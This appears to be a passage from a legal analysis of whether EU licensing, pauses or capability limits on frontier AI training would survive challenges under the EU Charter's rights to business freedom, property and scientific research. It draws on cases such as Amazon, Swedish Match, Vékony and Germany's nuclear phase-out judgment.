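The judgment is under appeal. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, a summary updated on 18 October 2026, lists appeals by Amazon (C-40/26 P) and the Commission (C-47/26 P), and no ruling on either. The Commission won the case but objects that the General Court should not have let Amazon use the indirect route against certain provisions, according to MLex's *Amazon ruling over Digital Services Act obligations challenged by EU Commission* (2026). In the General Court, the Commission had accepted that Amazon could challenge the threshold, but not the duties that followed from it. If the Court of Justice agrees with the Commission, a developer refused a licence could still challenge the licence requirement when contesting the refusal, but might have to challenge the duties attached to a licence separately.

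Other companies have also lost. The online fashion retailer Zalando lost in September 2025 and has appealed, and in October 2026 the General Court rejected a challenge by the operator of the pornography site Stripchat. The Stripchat case concerned legal certainty, equal treatment and the right to be heard, according to the subject headings in InfoEUROPA's *Sentencia TGUE. Asunto T-134/24. Technius LTD/Comisión* (2026). Peers notes that the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the same regime in August 2026, so its provider, OpenAI, now has duties of the kind Amazon contested.

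### Why Article 16 is a weak right

Much of the court's deference towards the legislature in *Amazon* comes from *Sky Österreich v ORF* (2013). Sky, a pay-television company, held the exclusive right to broadcast Europa League football in Austria and said it spent several million euros a year on the licence and production. The public broadcaster ORF had agreed to pay €700 a minute to use short clips in its news. An EU directive then limited the payment to any extra cost of giving ORF access to the satellite signal, and there was none.

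The Court of Justice agreed that the directive interfered with Sky's business freedom, because Sky could no longer choose its contracting partner or its price. But it accepted a "broad range of interventions" by public authorities, because Article 16 is worded more like some of the Charter's social provisions than like its other freedoms. The directive left the core of the freedom intact, because Sky could still broadcast the matches and sell the rights. The public's right to information could therefore take priority over Sky's freedom of contract.

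National constitutional courts had been more generous to broadcasters. Those in Germany and Austria had considered it disproportionate to make broadcasters give away news clips of this kind for nothing. *The freedom to conduct a business and the right to receive information for free*, a note on the judgment, calls the difference from their case law remarkable. A company with a good claim under its national constitution may therefore have a poor one under the Charter.

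Neves (2023), in *The freedom to conduct a business as a driver for AI governance*, argues that Article 16 is not a diminished right and that the urgency of regulating AI cannot by itself justify restricting it. A court could accept both points and still uphold a licence, since the government would cite the danger as well as the urgency. Neves's argument is more useful against a law passed hastily after an alarming incident, before anyone has studied the burdens it would impose.

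A developer can also cite *Sky Österreich* against paragraph 79. In that case, the Court of Justice stated that a legislature choosing between several suitable measures must take the least onerous, and it examined whether a directive allowing higher payments would have worked as well. It concluded that higher prices might deter some broadcasters from asking for clips. The General Court could have decided *Amazon* the same way, because it went on to find that each of Amazon's alternatives would have been less effective. The Court of Justice could therefore reject paragraph 79 on appeal without changing the result. Developers would then have a better chance of arguing that supervision after release is enough, though they would still have to show that it works as well as a licence.

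### Banning a whole product

Both Sky and Amazon could carry on their business. Swedish Match, a tobacco company, faced an outright ban in every EU country except Sweden on selling snus, a moist tobacco that users place under the lip. The Court of Justice upheld the ban in 2004. The Charter was not yet binding, so the court applied the older freedom to pursue an economic activity, from which Article 16 derives.

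Swedish Match could point out that cigarettes, which are more dangerous than snus, remained on sale. According to Tobacco Control Laws' summary of the judgment, *The Queen on the Application of Swedish Match AB, et al* (2004), the court found the ban proportionate and supported by enough scientific evidence. It saw sufficient reason to treat snus differently from chewing tobacco, partly because snus was new to most of the countries concerned. The court also held that a company has no property right in a share of the market.

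A capability limit would similarly ban new products and leave older ones on sale. The snus case suggests that a legislature may stop a new danger from spreading without first removing every existing one. A developer could reply that the evidence was better in that case. Nobody disputed that snus contains nicotine or that nicotine is addictive, whereas the dangers of a model that has not yet been trained are a forecast.

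In a companion case, a German district authority had barred Arnold André from selling oral tobacco imported by Swedish Match. The company argued that the science had advanced by the time the EU renewed its ban in 2001. The Court of Justice held that the ban was not manifestly inappropriate, as Tobacco Control Laws' *Arnold André v Landrat des Kreises Herford* records. The court upheld the ban again in 2018, in a judgment that Delhomme discusses in *The Ban on Tobacco for Oral Use Upheld by the Court*. An AI developer might therefore wait a long time for reassuring research to make a capability limit unlawful.

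All these rulings concerned sales, whereas a training licence restricts production. The closest tobacco precedent is *British American Tobacco* (2002), in which the Court of Justice upheld an EU ban on manufacturing cigarettes above a set tar level, even for export, partly because exported cigarettes might be smuggled back in. A government could make the same argument about a model trained in Europe for customers elsewhere, because stolen weights could be copied back into the EU far more easily than cigarettes could be smuggled.

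### When business freedom has helped a company

In *Scarlet v SABAM* (2011), SABAM, a Belgian organisation that manages music copyright, had obtained an order requiring the internet provider Scarlet to filter its customers' traffic for illegal file-sharing. The filter would have monitored all communications on Scarlet's network indefinitely, at Scarlet's expense, and protected even works that did not yet exist. The Court of Justice called this a serious infringement of Scarlet's freedom to conduct its business because Scarlet would have to install a "complicated, costly, permanent computer system", as quoted by Out-Law News.

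The rights of Scarlet's customers strengthened its case, because the filter would have processed their personal data and, as the European Audiovisual Observatory explains in its summary, might have blocked lawful communications. The court weighed business freedom, data protection and freedom of information together against copyright, so it is unclear whether Scarlet would have won on business freedom alone. In *UPC Telekabel Wien* (2014), the court allowed an order requiring a provider to block a particular website. That order let the provider choose its own method and escape liability by showing that it had taken all reasonable measures.

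*Alemo-Herron* (2013) is a purer victory for business freedom. A London council had outsourced its leisure services, and the staff eventually passed to a private company, Parkwood. Their contracts tied their pay to agreements negotiated between local authorities and trade unions. Parkwood could not take part in those negotiations but was expected to pay the agreed rates. The Court of Justice held that binding the company to future agreements it had no say in could affect the very essence of its freedom to conduct a business. In *Asklepios* (2017), however, the Court accepted similar clauses where national law gave the new employer ways to adjust the terms.

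Both cases were disputes between private parties, and neither led the court to annul an EU law. The court was interpreting EU directives that called for a fair balance or for measures that were not unnecessarily costly. Business freedom can also help a company defend itself against an individual. In *Achbita* (2017), an employer had dismissed a Muslim woman who would not remove her headscarf. The court accepted the company's wish to appear neutral as a legitimate aim because it related to Article 16, according to the legal blog EU Law Analysis. These cases offer little help to an AI developer challenging a statute that the EU adopted to protect the public.

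Scarlet and Parkwood also faced open-ended burdens that someone else controlled. Scarlet would have had to filter for every work SABAM's members might ever produce, and Parkwood would have had to pay wages set by others. A licensing law could create the same problem if the authority could add conditions at any time without hearing the developer, or if a pause had no end date. The pause proposed in Washington would be vulnerable to this argument in Europe, because developers could do nothing to end it. Vague criteria are a related weakness, as the Court of Justice showed in *AGET Iraklis* (2016), a case about Greek permits for collective redundancies.

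### A licence that stops the business

A developer refused a training licence would try to distinguish *Amazon* by arguing that the refusal stops the activity for which the company exists, whereas Amazon could go on trading. The General Court had noted that the duties did not prevent Amazon from running a marketplace, and Amazon did not claim that they affected the essence of its freedom to conduct a business.

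This difference probably would not establish a breach of the essence of the freedom, since the company could still do other business, but it would help the company argue for the stricter review that *Digital Rights Ireland* allows for serious interferences. In *Amazon*, the General Court cited that judgment for the general proportionality test, then applied the lenient standard without discussing whether the interference was serious enough to require stricter review. A developer whose main project an authority had stopped could fairly insist that the court address that question.

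*Swedish Match* is the main obstacle to a developer's challenge, because the Court of Justice did not review the law strictly even though it completely banned a product. The developer could reply that Swedish Match could still sell in Sweden and had other tobacco products, while a start-up with a single frontier model might have no other business. But the courts have accepted that laws serving an important aim may ruin some companies' plans, and a business that depends entirely on one regulated product has taken a known risk. The developer's argument would be stronger if it had started before anyone proposed a licence. Even then, a court might find a transitional period sufficient, and any claim to compensation for lost investment would depend on the right to property.

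The strength of a developer's claim depends on the measure it challenges. The claim is weakest against a publication restriction, because the company can still sell access to its model. A refused deployment licence may cost the most money, because the company has already paid for training, but it can keep the model, use it in-house, improve it and apply again. A refused training licence comes before most of that spending but leaves the company with no model to improve. A capability limit is the most serious, because the company cannot get permission to exceed it, however much safety work it does. A court would probably still uphold a temporary limit that the legislature had to review at fixed intervals. A permanent limit would be harder to defend, particularly if the legislature had never explained why licensing would not be enough, but the tobacco cases suggest that business freedom alone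 would not defeat it.

### Does licensing favour the companies already ahead?

Opponents of licensing often argue that it protects the leading companies from competition. An established developer has lawyers, a testing team and income from models already on sale, while a newcomer may run out of money waiting for approval. *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) provides some evidence of this under the AI Act. It drew on 15 interviews and a workshop with companies and civil society groups, and reported that the Act places a disproportionate burden on smaller firms and that compliance can become a competitive advantage. The sample was small and the study did not cover licensing, but waiting for permission would plausibly widen the gap between large and small firms.

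Supporters of licensing can reply that a high threshold exempts nearly all small developers, because anyone who can pay for a frontier training run can probably pay for an application. In *Amazon*, the General Court did not object to a law that placed its heaviest duties on the largest companies. This reply becomes weaker as computing gets cheaper, because a fixed threshold would gradually cover smaller firms. The legislature could raise the threshold over time, scale the fees to a company's revenue and set deadlines for decisions. A capability limit might help newcomers, because the leaders would have to stop at the limit while others caught up.

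Amazon claimed that recommendations without profiling would favour large sellers over small ones. The General Court held that such an effect, even if real, would not show a breach of Amazon's own business freedom. A large developer therefore could not win its case by arguing that licensing harms start-ups. A start-up could bring its own claim, since Article 16 covers free competition, but it would face the same lenient review.

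A start-up's prospects would improve if the law exempted models already on sale but refused a licence to a new one that was no more capable. *Hartlauer*, on Austrian dental clinics, supports a challenge to a scheme that restricts one provider while leaving another free to offer the same service. The government would cite the snus ban, under which older tobacco products stayed on the market, but it would have to explain why the new model was more dangerous than the old ones. If its only answer was that the older models had arrived first, the start-up would have a good chance of winning.

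## Are model weights, licences and trade secrets protected as property?

If a licensing law stopped a developer from training or selling a model, the developer would probably also claim interference with its property rights. Article 17 of the Charter gives everyone the right to own, use, dispose of and bequeath their lawfully acquired possessions, and adds that intellectual property "shall be protected". Its counterpart in the ECHR is Article 1 of Protocol No. 1 (Protocol 1), as Schabas notes in *Article 1. Protection of property* (2015), so a property claim in Luxembourg would draw heavily on Strasbourg case law. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Business and Human Rights* (2026) notes that the right to property is the only Convention right that expressly extends to legal persons, so companies can bring such a claim.

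### Taking property and controlling its use

Both texts distinguish between depriving someone of a possession and controlling how they use it. Article 17 allows deprivation only in the public interest, under conditions laid down by law, and with compensation. It does not mention compensation for rules on use. Protocol 1 does not mention compensation at all, but *Protection of Property and the ECHR* (2017) describes how the Strasbourg court came to require states to compensate people they deprive of ownership. A developer would therefore want a court to treat a ban as a deprivation, while the government would want it treated as a control of use.

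The government would usually win that argument, as the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Tre Traktörer Aktiebolag v. Sweden* (1989) illustrates. The company ran Le Cardinal, a restaurant in Helsingborg. A tax audit had found large discrepancies in the alcohol sales of the restaurant's former operator, another company with the same owner. The county authority first issued only a serious warning, but the national health board overruled it, and in July 1983 the county revoked the alcohol licence with immediate effect. The company said the restaurant had to close the next day.

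Sweden argued that a licence to serve alcohol was not a possession. The court replied that the economic interests connected with running the restaurant were possessions, and that losing the licence had reduced the restaurant's value. But it did not find a deprivation, because the company still had the lease and the contents of the premises, which it sold the following year. The court therefore treated the revocation as a control of use and asked whether Sweden had struck a fair balance between the company's interests and the public's. It called the measure severe and accepted that milder ones were available, but found unanimously that Sweden had not violated the right to property, because states have a wide margin of appreciation and Sweden was pursuing a long-standing policy against alcohol abuse.

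### Why a licence can be property when future profit is not

Protocol 1 protects what people already have, along with "legitimate expectations" that have a sufficient basis in national law. It does not guarantee a right to acquire property, so the profits a developer expects from its next model are not possessions. If expected profits counted as possessions, almost any new tax or safety rule would interfere with somebody's property. In *Energyworks Cartagena* (2024), one of the decisions in the business guide, a Spanish energy company could not complain that the government had changed its subsidies, because the change affected only future income. Politicians' promises do not normally create a legitimate expectation either.

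A licence holder has a stronger claim to property protection than an applicant, because it already has the state's permission and has often built something in reliance on it. In *Pine Valley* (1991), Irish developers had bought land because it came with outline planning permission, and the Strasbourg court treated the permission as part of their property. In *Eólica de S. Julião* (2024), by contrast, a Portuguese company had no possession to protect because it had not provided the noise study required to license its wind turbines. An AI developer that had not yet passed a required safety evaluation would probably fail for the same reason.

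Under the case law in the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 1 of Protocol No. 1* (2025), a revocable right, such as a licence, can be a possession until the state revokes it. However, the court will more readily accept the loss if the holder knew from the start that the right was precarious.

László Vékony's family had sold tobacco in their grocery in Sopron, Hungary, since 1994, and tobacco made up about a third of their turnover. In September 2012, Hungary made tobacco retail a state monopoly to reduce smoking by minors, and replaced about 42,000 points of sale with some 6,800 new licences. Vékony applied for a licence and learned in April 2013 that he had not got one. The authorities gave no reasons, and he could not appeal. He had to stop selling tobacco in July, received no compensation, and the family closed the shop.

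In *Vékony v. Hungary* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights again found a control of use and a wide margin of appreciation, but this time it found a violation. Unlike the restaurant company in Sweden, Vékony had done nothing wrong. Ten months from the law's enactment to the end of sales was too short for a business that had held a licence for nearly twenty years. The new scheme gave existing retailers no priority, and the court described the way Hungary awarded the licences as "verging on arbitrariness".

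The court awarded him 15,000 euros for lost business and distress. Two judges who agreed with the result explained that the lost business portion represented the profit he would have made during a reasonable transition period. On that view, Hungary could end his tobacco sales for good but had to give him time to adapt. In a later Hungarian case, the European Court of Human Rights let retailers who had taken part in the tender complain, but not the two applicants who had not. A developer that lost its licence in a similar reform should therefore apply for a new one even if it expects a refusal.

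### Weights, chips and trade secrets

The Strasbourg court has not ruled on model weights. Copyright in them is doubtful because it protects a human author's creative choices, whereas training sets the weights automatically. But the court defines "possessions" independently of how national law classifies an asset, and they need not be physical. The UK Human Rights Blog's *Protocol 1 Article 1* lists patents, company shares and business goodwill as examples. In *Anheuser-Busch* (2007), even an application to register a trademark gave the company a protected interest. A developer that earns money from its weights and keeps others from copying them would very probably have a possession.

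A ban on running a trained model would be a control of use, because the developer would keep the weights and might still be able to study them, make a less capable version from them or sell them where they are lawful. If the law forbade all of that too, the developer would have a better argument that it had been deprived of its property, though still not a strong one.

An order to delete the weights goes further, since it destroys the asset. The business guide treats Russia's seizure and destruction of imported alcohol, in *Uniya* (2014), as a clear case of interference with possessions. But destruction is not always a deprivation in the legal sense. In *Handyside*, English authorities had destroyed copies of a schoolbook that the courts had found obscene, and the Strasbourg court treated this as a control of use, because states may destroy things lawfully found to be illicit and dangerous.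 In *Booker Aquaculture* (2003), the Court of Justice similarly allowed the authorities to order the destruction of fish stocks during an outbreak of disease without compensating the farms.

A government could compare a dangerous model to the diseased fish. The developer would reply that the fish were demonstrably infected, whereas the danger of its model is disputed. It would add that the authority could have sealed the weights in secure storage, which is a good necessity argument unless the authority can show a real risk of theft.

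Idle chips resemble the billboards in *Pannon Plakát* (2022). Hungary had restricted roadside advertising, leaving companies with billboards that they could sell only for parts. The Strasbourg court found an interference because the billboards had lost their value for their main purpose, although the companies still owned them. An AI developer would usually lose less, because it could use the same chips to train models below the limit, run existing models or rent out computing time. Its claim would be stronger if a pause covered most of the market and the price of chips collapsed.

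Trade secrets are harder to classify, because their value lies in other people not knowing them. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 protects information that is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and is subject to reasonable steps to keep it secret. A training method or a data recipe could easily qualify. The directive does not give the holder a monopoly, so a rival that independently discovers the same method may use it. It also does not override laws that require companies to disclose secrets to public authorities in the public interest.

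Who receives the secret therefore matters a great deal. In *ABNA* (2005), the Court of Justice struck down a directive's requirement that makers of animal feed tell customers, on request, exactly what their feed contained, because customers could copy the recipes. It upheld a duty to state the proportion of each ingredient within a margin of 15 per cent. A licensing law could probably require a developer to explain its training methods to a public evaluator bound by confidentiality, as the AI Act already binds the authorities that enforce it. Such a duty would resemble the administrative burdens that the General Court accepted under Article 17 in *Amazon*. A duty to publish the methods, or to show them to an evaluator that also worked for a competitor, would be much harder to defend, because the developer could never make the information secret again.

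### Germany's nuclear phase-out

The German Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* (2016), case 1 BvR 2821/11, is the fullest European judgment on closing down a dangerous industry. The court applied the property clause of the German constitution, so the judgment does not bind either of the European courts, but it dealt with much the same questions as an AI capability limit would raise.

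Germany had decided in 2002 to phase out nuclear power. The law gave each plant a fixed allowance of electricity it could still produce and let its owner transfer part of that allowance to other plants, but set no closing dates. In late 2010, a new government granted extra allowances worth about twelve more years per plant. The Fukushima disaster in Japan happened three months later. In the summer of 2011, parliament cancelled the extra allowances and set a closing date for every plant. E.ON, RWE and Vattenfall, which belongs to the Swedish state, complained to the court. DW's *German utilities win nuclear dispute* reports that the power companies put their total losses at about 19 billion euros.

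The court rejected the companies' main claim, that parliament had expropriated them. Under German law an expropriation requires the state to acquire the property for itself or someone else, and nobody had acquired the power plants. The court held that a nuclear licence was not property in itself, since it merely lifted a ban on a dangerous activity, and that prospects of profit were not property either. The plants were property, and so was the right to use them within the limits of the law. The electricity allowances therefore had some protection as a measure of that use. The Strasbourg approach to licences differs in form, but both courts protect the business built on a permission more than the permission itself.

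Parliament could also change its mind without new evidence. German reactors were no more dangerous after Fukushima than before, and the companies called the reversal irrational. The court replied that whether to tolerate a technology with a very small chance of enormous damage is largely a political decision, which may depend on what the public accepts. It also rejected the argument that Germans would still face risks from foreign reactors near the border, because the law reduced the risk at home. A government defending a capability limit would cite that passage against a developer that pointed to models built abroad. The comparison is imperfect, because closing a German reactor removes the risk from that reactor, whereas a foreign company might build the same model that a European developer had given up.

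The companies did win on two points. The 2002 allowances, part of a settlement, were meant to let the owners recover their investment and make a reasonable profit before their plants closed. Under the new closing dates, Vattenfall could not use about 46,000 gigawatt-hours in its own plants, roughly 30 per cent of its original allowance, and RWE could not use between 36,000 and 42,000. Their competitors E.ON and EnBW had capacity to spare. The court found this burden unreasonable and the difference in treatment unjustified.

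Parliament could cancel the extra allowances of 2010 without compensation, because they were a political grant for which the companies had given nothing in return. But it had encouraged the companies to invest in their plants, so it had to provide some settlement for money they had spent because of the extension between 28 October 2010, when parliament voted for it, and 16 March 2011, when the government announced a moratorium. Anyone who had invested before the vote, relying on a coalition agreement or a draft bill, had done so at their own risk.

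Parliament had until 30 June 2018 to correct the law, and the closing dates stayed in force in the meantime. It could extend the lives of some plants, make it possible to sell unused allowances on reasonable terms, or pay the companies, though it did not have to pay the full value. According to Abravito's *German Constitutional Court rules in favour of Vattenfall*, the court later ordered Germany to rework its compensation scheme completely.

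Together with *Vékony*, this judgment suggests that the right to property seldom determines whether a state may close a dangerous business. It mostly affects how much notice the owners get and what the state pays them.

### A billion-euro training run

Suppose a European lab has spent one billion euros on a new model when an EU capability limit takes effect. It spent 600 million on chips and a data centre, and 400 million on electricity, staff and data for a training run that is three-quarters finished. The lab must stop training at once. It asks a court to annul the limit or, failing that, to order the EU to compensate it.

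The lab's chips and partly trained weights are its property, but its expected profits are not. The limit is a control of use because the lab keeps everything it owns. A court would be very unlikely to annul the limit on property grounds if the legislature had a serious reason for it.

The usual way to reduce such a loss is a transition period, and the German court preferred exemptions and transitional rules to compensation. In the nuclear case, these would have placed little burden on the public. The electricity that Vattenfall and RWE could not produce came to about eight and a half years of one reactor's output, compared with about 262 years' worth in the 2002 allowances. But letting one lab finish one training run could create the model that the limit was meant to prevent. The legislature could let the lab keep and sell the version it had reached, if that version was below the limit. Otherwise,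 it would have a better reason to compensate the lab than to exempt it, since compensation does not increase the danger.

The strength of the lab's claim depends on when it spent the money. The claim would be strongest if the EU had licensed this training run and then changed the law. If the lab had started without a licence but before anyone proposed a limit, it could still argue that it had relied on the law as it stood. Its claim would be weaker for money spent after the Commission had formally proposed the limit, because the German court accepts that a bill can undermine trust in the existing law. The gravel-pit owners in *Fredin v Sweden* (1991) lost on similar grounds. Sweden had revoked their permit without compensation after they had invested in the pit, but they had known this might happen and Sweden had given them a reasonable time to close.

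Even the lab's best claim would be for well under a billion euros. The lab can still use or sell the 600 million euros' worth of hardware, so it could claim only for any value the hardware has lost. If the unfinished model is worth 150 million in a permitted form, 250 million of the spending on the run is wasted, and a court following the German approach could accept a settlement below that figure.

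The lab would struggle to get compensation from the EU if the law did not provide for it. In *FIAMM* (2008), the Court of Justice held that the EU is not generally liable for losses caused by lawful legislation. The Court left open a claim where a law impairs the very substance of the right to property in a disproportionate and intolerable way, perhaps because the law offers no compensation. The lab would find that test hard to meet while it still owned a data centre full of working chips. It would do better to press for a compensation clause while the legislature was still debating the limit.

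## Is building a frontier model protected as scientific research?

A developer challenging an AI licensing requirement would seldom win by relying on its freedom to conduct a business or its right to property. It would therefore have good reason to describe its work as scientific research, which Article 13 of the Charter protects in stronger terms. No European court has decided whether training a large model counts as research under Article 13, or whether a company can claim that protection at all.

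### The two sentences of Article 13

The first sentence frees "the arts and scientific research" from constraint, without specifying who must carry them out. Users and artists might rely on the arts half to claim access to a model, but that is separate from building one. The second sentence requires respect for academic freedom, a term that lawyers mostly associate with universities. Eurac Research, an institute in northern Italy, notes that research is free of constraint while academic freedom must only be "respected". On a literal reading, someone running an experiment would have a stronger right than a professor defending a faculty's independence, but the Court of Justice has never said so.

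According to the official Explanations, which FRA's *Article 13* page reproduces, scientists must exercise research freedom with regard to human dignity, which Article 1 of the Charter protects. This requirement matters most for experiments on people. Training a model on text would rarely raise the issue, but testing whether a model can manipulate people without their knowledge might.

The Explanations also allow the limitations that Article 10 of the ECHR permits for freedom of expression. Article 10 has a closed list of aims, including national security, public safety, the prevention of crime, the protection of health and the rights of others. A training licence meant to prevent a biological attack fits several of them. A law that slowed AI research to protect jobs, or to let European companies catch up, would be much harder to justify under any of them. A government defending such a law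 would have to argue that its aim need only satisfy Article 52(1), which accepts any objective of general interest.

### What the court decided about Central European University

In 2017, Hungary changed its higher education law so that a university based outside the European Economic Area could teach for degrees in Hungary only if its home state had a treaty with the Hungarian government. Foreign universities also had to teach in their home country. The rules threatened Central European University in Budapest, which was accredited in New York State but did not teach there.

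In *European Commission v Hungary* (2020), case C-66/18, the Court of Justice found that both rules breached Article 13, the freedom to found educational establishments and the freedom to conduct a business. It also found that Hungary had broken world trade rules and EU law on free movement.

The ECHR does not mention academic freedom, so the Strasbourg court protects it through freedom of expression, mostly in cases about what individual academics have said in public. *Mapping Article 13* (Kosta and Müller-Elmau, 2026) finds that the Court of Justice went further and recognised at least three dimensions of the right. Individual academics have freedoms connected with expression. The state may not deprive universities of their organisational structure. It must also protect their autonomy against threats from any source, which could include a wealthy donor or a company.

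Hungary breached the second of these guarantees. The court held that its rules could endanger the universities' academic activity and so deprive them of the autonomous structure they needed for research and teaching. It found this breach although Hungary had not closed a university. Renáta Uitz, who worked at Central European University, notes in Verfassungsblog's *Finally* (2020) that the government never revoked the university's operating licence. The university moved to Vienna anyway, and the judgment came more than three years after the law.

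Hungary's justifications were weak. The treaty requirement let the government interfere arbitrarily, because a university could not make two states sign a treaty. Hungary also gave no concrete account of the threat to public order it claimed to be preventing, and requiring a university to teach in its home country did not prevent fraud in Hungary. The court had already made these findings under trade and free movement law, and it referred back to them in its Charter analysis.

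The judgment therefore gives little guidance on how much weight academic freedom carries. The rules did not serve the aims Hungary gave for them, so the court never had to weigh academic freedom against a real danger. It also found, for the same reasons, that the rules breached the freedom to conduct a business, so the case does not show that judges review restrictions on research more strictly than restrictions on trade. The court decided the case under the second sentence of Article 13, so it did not define scientific research or say who may claim the freedom to do it. Kosta and Müller-Elmau's book describes the case as the only judgment on Article 13 so far, and adds that the court did not explain the purpose of the right, on which its future scope depends.

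The case is still relevant to drafting AI licences. If the EU accepted applications only from developers whose home country had signed an AI safety agreement with it, an American university with a campus in Europe would face much the same obstacle as Central European University did. The EU might have better reasons than Hungary had, but it would need to state them in detail.

### Can a company do science?

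The text of Article 13 supports including company laboratories. It protects research in one sentence and deals with academia in another, which would be odd if the first covered only universities. The Explanations derive research freedom from freedom of expression, and the Strasbourg court held in *Autronic v Switzerland* (1990) that a commercial company can rely on freedom of expression. Excluding companies would also leave research freedom with little to protect in this field, because they do most of the work on the largest models.

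Opponents can reply that research freedom exists to protect independent inquiry, whereas a company's management chooses the questions, may forbid publication and can end a project because it will not sell. Article 16 already protects the company's freedom to conduct a business. If the company could obtain stricter review of regulation by describing its product development as research, chemical and pharmaceutical companies would do the same, and lenient review of economic regulation would soon disappear.

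Kosta and Müller-Elmau set out three common justifications for academic freedom, and the strength of a company lab's claim to protection differs under each. If the freedom exists to advance knowledge, a lab has a good claim only if it publishes. If it exists to inform democratic debate, a scientist who reveals a product's dangers has a better claim than the product's maker. If it protects personal autonomy, a company's scientists can rely on it more naturally than the company can. The book also argues, drawing on German constitutional thought, that Article 13 calls into question the view that science serves economic and political ends, which would be an awkward argument for a start-up to rely on.

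Existing EU legislation does not settle the matter. The preamble to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives scientific research a broad meaning that includes privately funded work and technological development. The 2019 copyright directive, however, limits its most generous data-mining exception to non-profit research organisations and cultural institutions such as libraries.

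EU legislators are debating how to define scientific research. In November 2025, the Commission proposed adding a definition to the GDPR as part of its "Digital Omnibus", a package of changes to EU digital law. Research would have to contribute to knowledge or apply it in new ways, aim at the growth of society's knowledge and wellbeing, and meet the ethical standards of its field. It could also have a commercial aim. *What Counts as Scientific Research?* (Wyber, 2026) describes the amendments that members of the European Parliament have since tabled. Some would confirm that developing, training and testing AI can be scientific research. Others, from the far left and the far right, would exclude the development, training or optimisation of AI. One of the two lead negotiators, Marina Kaljurand, would limit research to autonomous work in the public interest. The other, Aura Salla, prefers the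 OECD's definition.

Wyber, who speaks for a group representing researchers, universities and libraries, favours a clear definition and expects it to become a reference point for other EU laws. The definition could not bind the Court of Justice when it interprets the Charter, because ordinary legislation cannot narrow a fundamental right. But the Court has almost no case law on Article 13, so it would probably look at the definition, and a company would much prefer the Commission's version to Kaljurand's.

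### Is a training run an experiment?

Building a frontier model takes many training runs. Engineers first train small models that differ in a single respect, such as the mixture of data, and compare the results. They plot how performance improves with size and use the curve to choose settings for a much larger run. After that run, they train the model further so that it follows instructions and refuses some requests. The small comparisons look like ordinary laboratory science, and a training licence with a high threshold would not apply to them, so the dispute is over whether the large run is protected as research.

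The OECD's *Frascati Manual*, which governments use to measure research spending, requires research and development to be novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic, and transferable or reproducible. A large training run is usually systematic. Whether it is novel and creative depends on how far it departs from the previous run, and a company that only repeats a known method with more chips has a weaker case that it is doing research.

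The developer's best argument that a training run is research is that its outcome is uncertain. Scaling curves predict a model's average error quite well, but they predict much less reliably which tasks it will be able to do, and the developer can find that out only by training it. A government would have difficulty disputing this, because it would defend the licence requirement on the ground that nobody can tell in advance what a more capable model will do. However, to get a licence the developer must give the authority confidence that the model will be safe, and the run looks less like an experiment the more confidently the developer predicts its result.

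Reproducibility favours the government's case, because nobody else can check the results of a company that publishes neither its data nor its methods. Uncertainty is also weaker evidence of research than it seems, since the first flight of a new aircraft is uncertain too and the aircraft is still a product.

A single training run can be both an experiment and a stage of product development, and a court would probably treat it as both. Judges could accept that a commercial run falls under Article 13 but give the claim less weight the more the run serves sales rather than knowledge, much as advertising receives weaker protection under freedom of expression. This is an inference, but the alternative is to classify every run as wholly research or wholly product development, and few frontier runs would fit either category.

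### Where the AI Act draws the line

The AI Act has two exemptions for research. The first, in Article 2(6), excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A university that builds a model only to study how models learn can use this exemption permanently, but it would lose the exemption if it later sold the model, because research would no longer be the sole purpose.

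Article 2(8) exempts any research, testing or development activity on a system or model before its provider places it on the market or puts it into service. The exemption applies whatever the purpose, so a company preparing a product can use it too. It does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Recital 25 in the preamble says the Act should respect freedom of science and mentions "product-oriented" research separately from scientific research. The legislature evidently distinguished the two, but because it exempted both before release, it did not have to define the boundary between them.

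It is less clear how the exemptions apply to the largest models. The provider's duty to notify the Commission may arise while the model is still in training. A company that uses a finished model in-house to help build the next one may already have put a system into service, because the Act defines that term to include a provider's own use.

The exemptions give limited support to a company arguing that training is protected research. They show that the EU legislature considered freedom of science when it decided to regulate release rather than development, but not that the Charter required this choice. Legislatures often leave an activity unregulated because regulating it seems premature or expensive.

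A training licence would shift control from release to the start of training, and Article 2(8) would lose most of its effect above the licence's threshold. The legislature would then have to decide how to treat universities. Article 2(6) works because the Act mainly addresses harm from use, so a model that never leaves the laboratory can be ignored. A training licence is meant to address dangers that arise before release, such as the theft of the weights or a model that escapes its developers' control. Training a model for research would not reduce either danger, and a research exemption would also encourage companies to call every training run research until they wanted to sell the model.

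A licensing threshold of 10^25 operations could apply to universities in practice. A supercomputer that sustains 10^19 operations a second on a training run reaches that total in a million seconds, or about twelve days. JUPITER, a public research machine in Jülich, Germany, with about 24,000 AI chips, is roughly in that class. A university consortium that trained a model on the whole machine for a fortnight would need a licence.

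EU law already requires authorisation for some kinds of research, including projects that use live animals, clinical trials of medicines, and laboratory work with the more dangerous genetically modified micro-organisms. For animal projects, the authority normally has to decide within 40 working days. No judgment has tested these laws against Article 13, but their number makes it hard to argue that requiring a permit is in itself incompatible with free research. A developer would have to challenge the particular licence instead. It could argue, for instance, that animal researchers know what the authority will examine, whereas there is no agreed test for a model that does not yet exist.

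### Germany's gene technology judgment

The German constitution protects research even more firmly than Article 13 does. Its Article 5(3) declares science, research and teaching free and, unlike the Charter, has no written limitation clause. Since 1973 the Federal Constitutional Court has defined science as any serious and planned attempt to find the truth, and anyone who works this way can claim the right. The court's judgment of 24 November 2010 on the Genetic Engineering Act, case 1 BvF 2/05, addressed how the right can be limited when scientists disagree about a danger.

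The state government of Saxony-Anhalt had asked the court to strike down parts of the act. One provision set up a public register of all plots growing genetically modified plants, including field trials. Another imposed duties of care to keep modified material from spreading. A third made growers liable for contaminating neighbours' crops even if the growers had been careful, and if several growers might have caused the damage, each could have to pay for all of it. Critics said that the register would show vandals where field trials were and that the liability rules would deter researchers from outdoor experiments.

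The court accepted that the act restricted research freedom. Because that freedom has no limitation clause, a legislature could restrict it only by statute and only to protect something else that the constitution protects. The government could cite human life and health, the property and occupations of neighbouring farmers, and the natural foundations of life, which the constitution protects partly for future generations. The court then applied the usual proportionality test.

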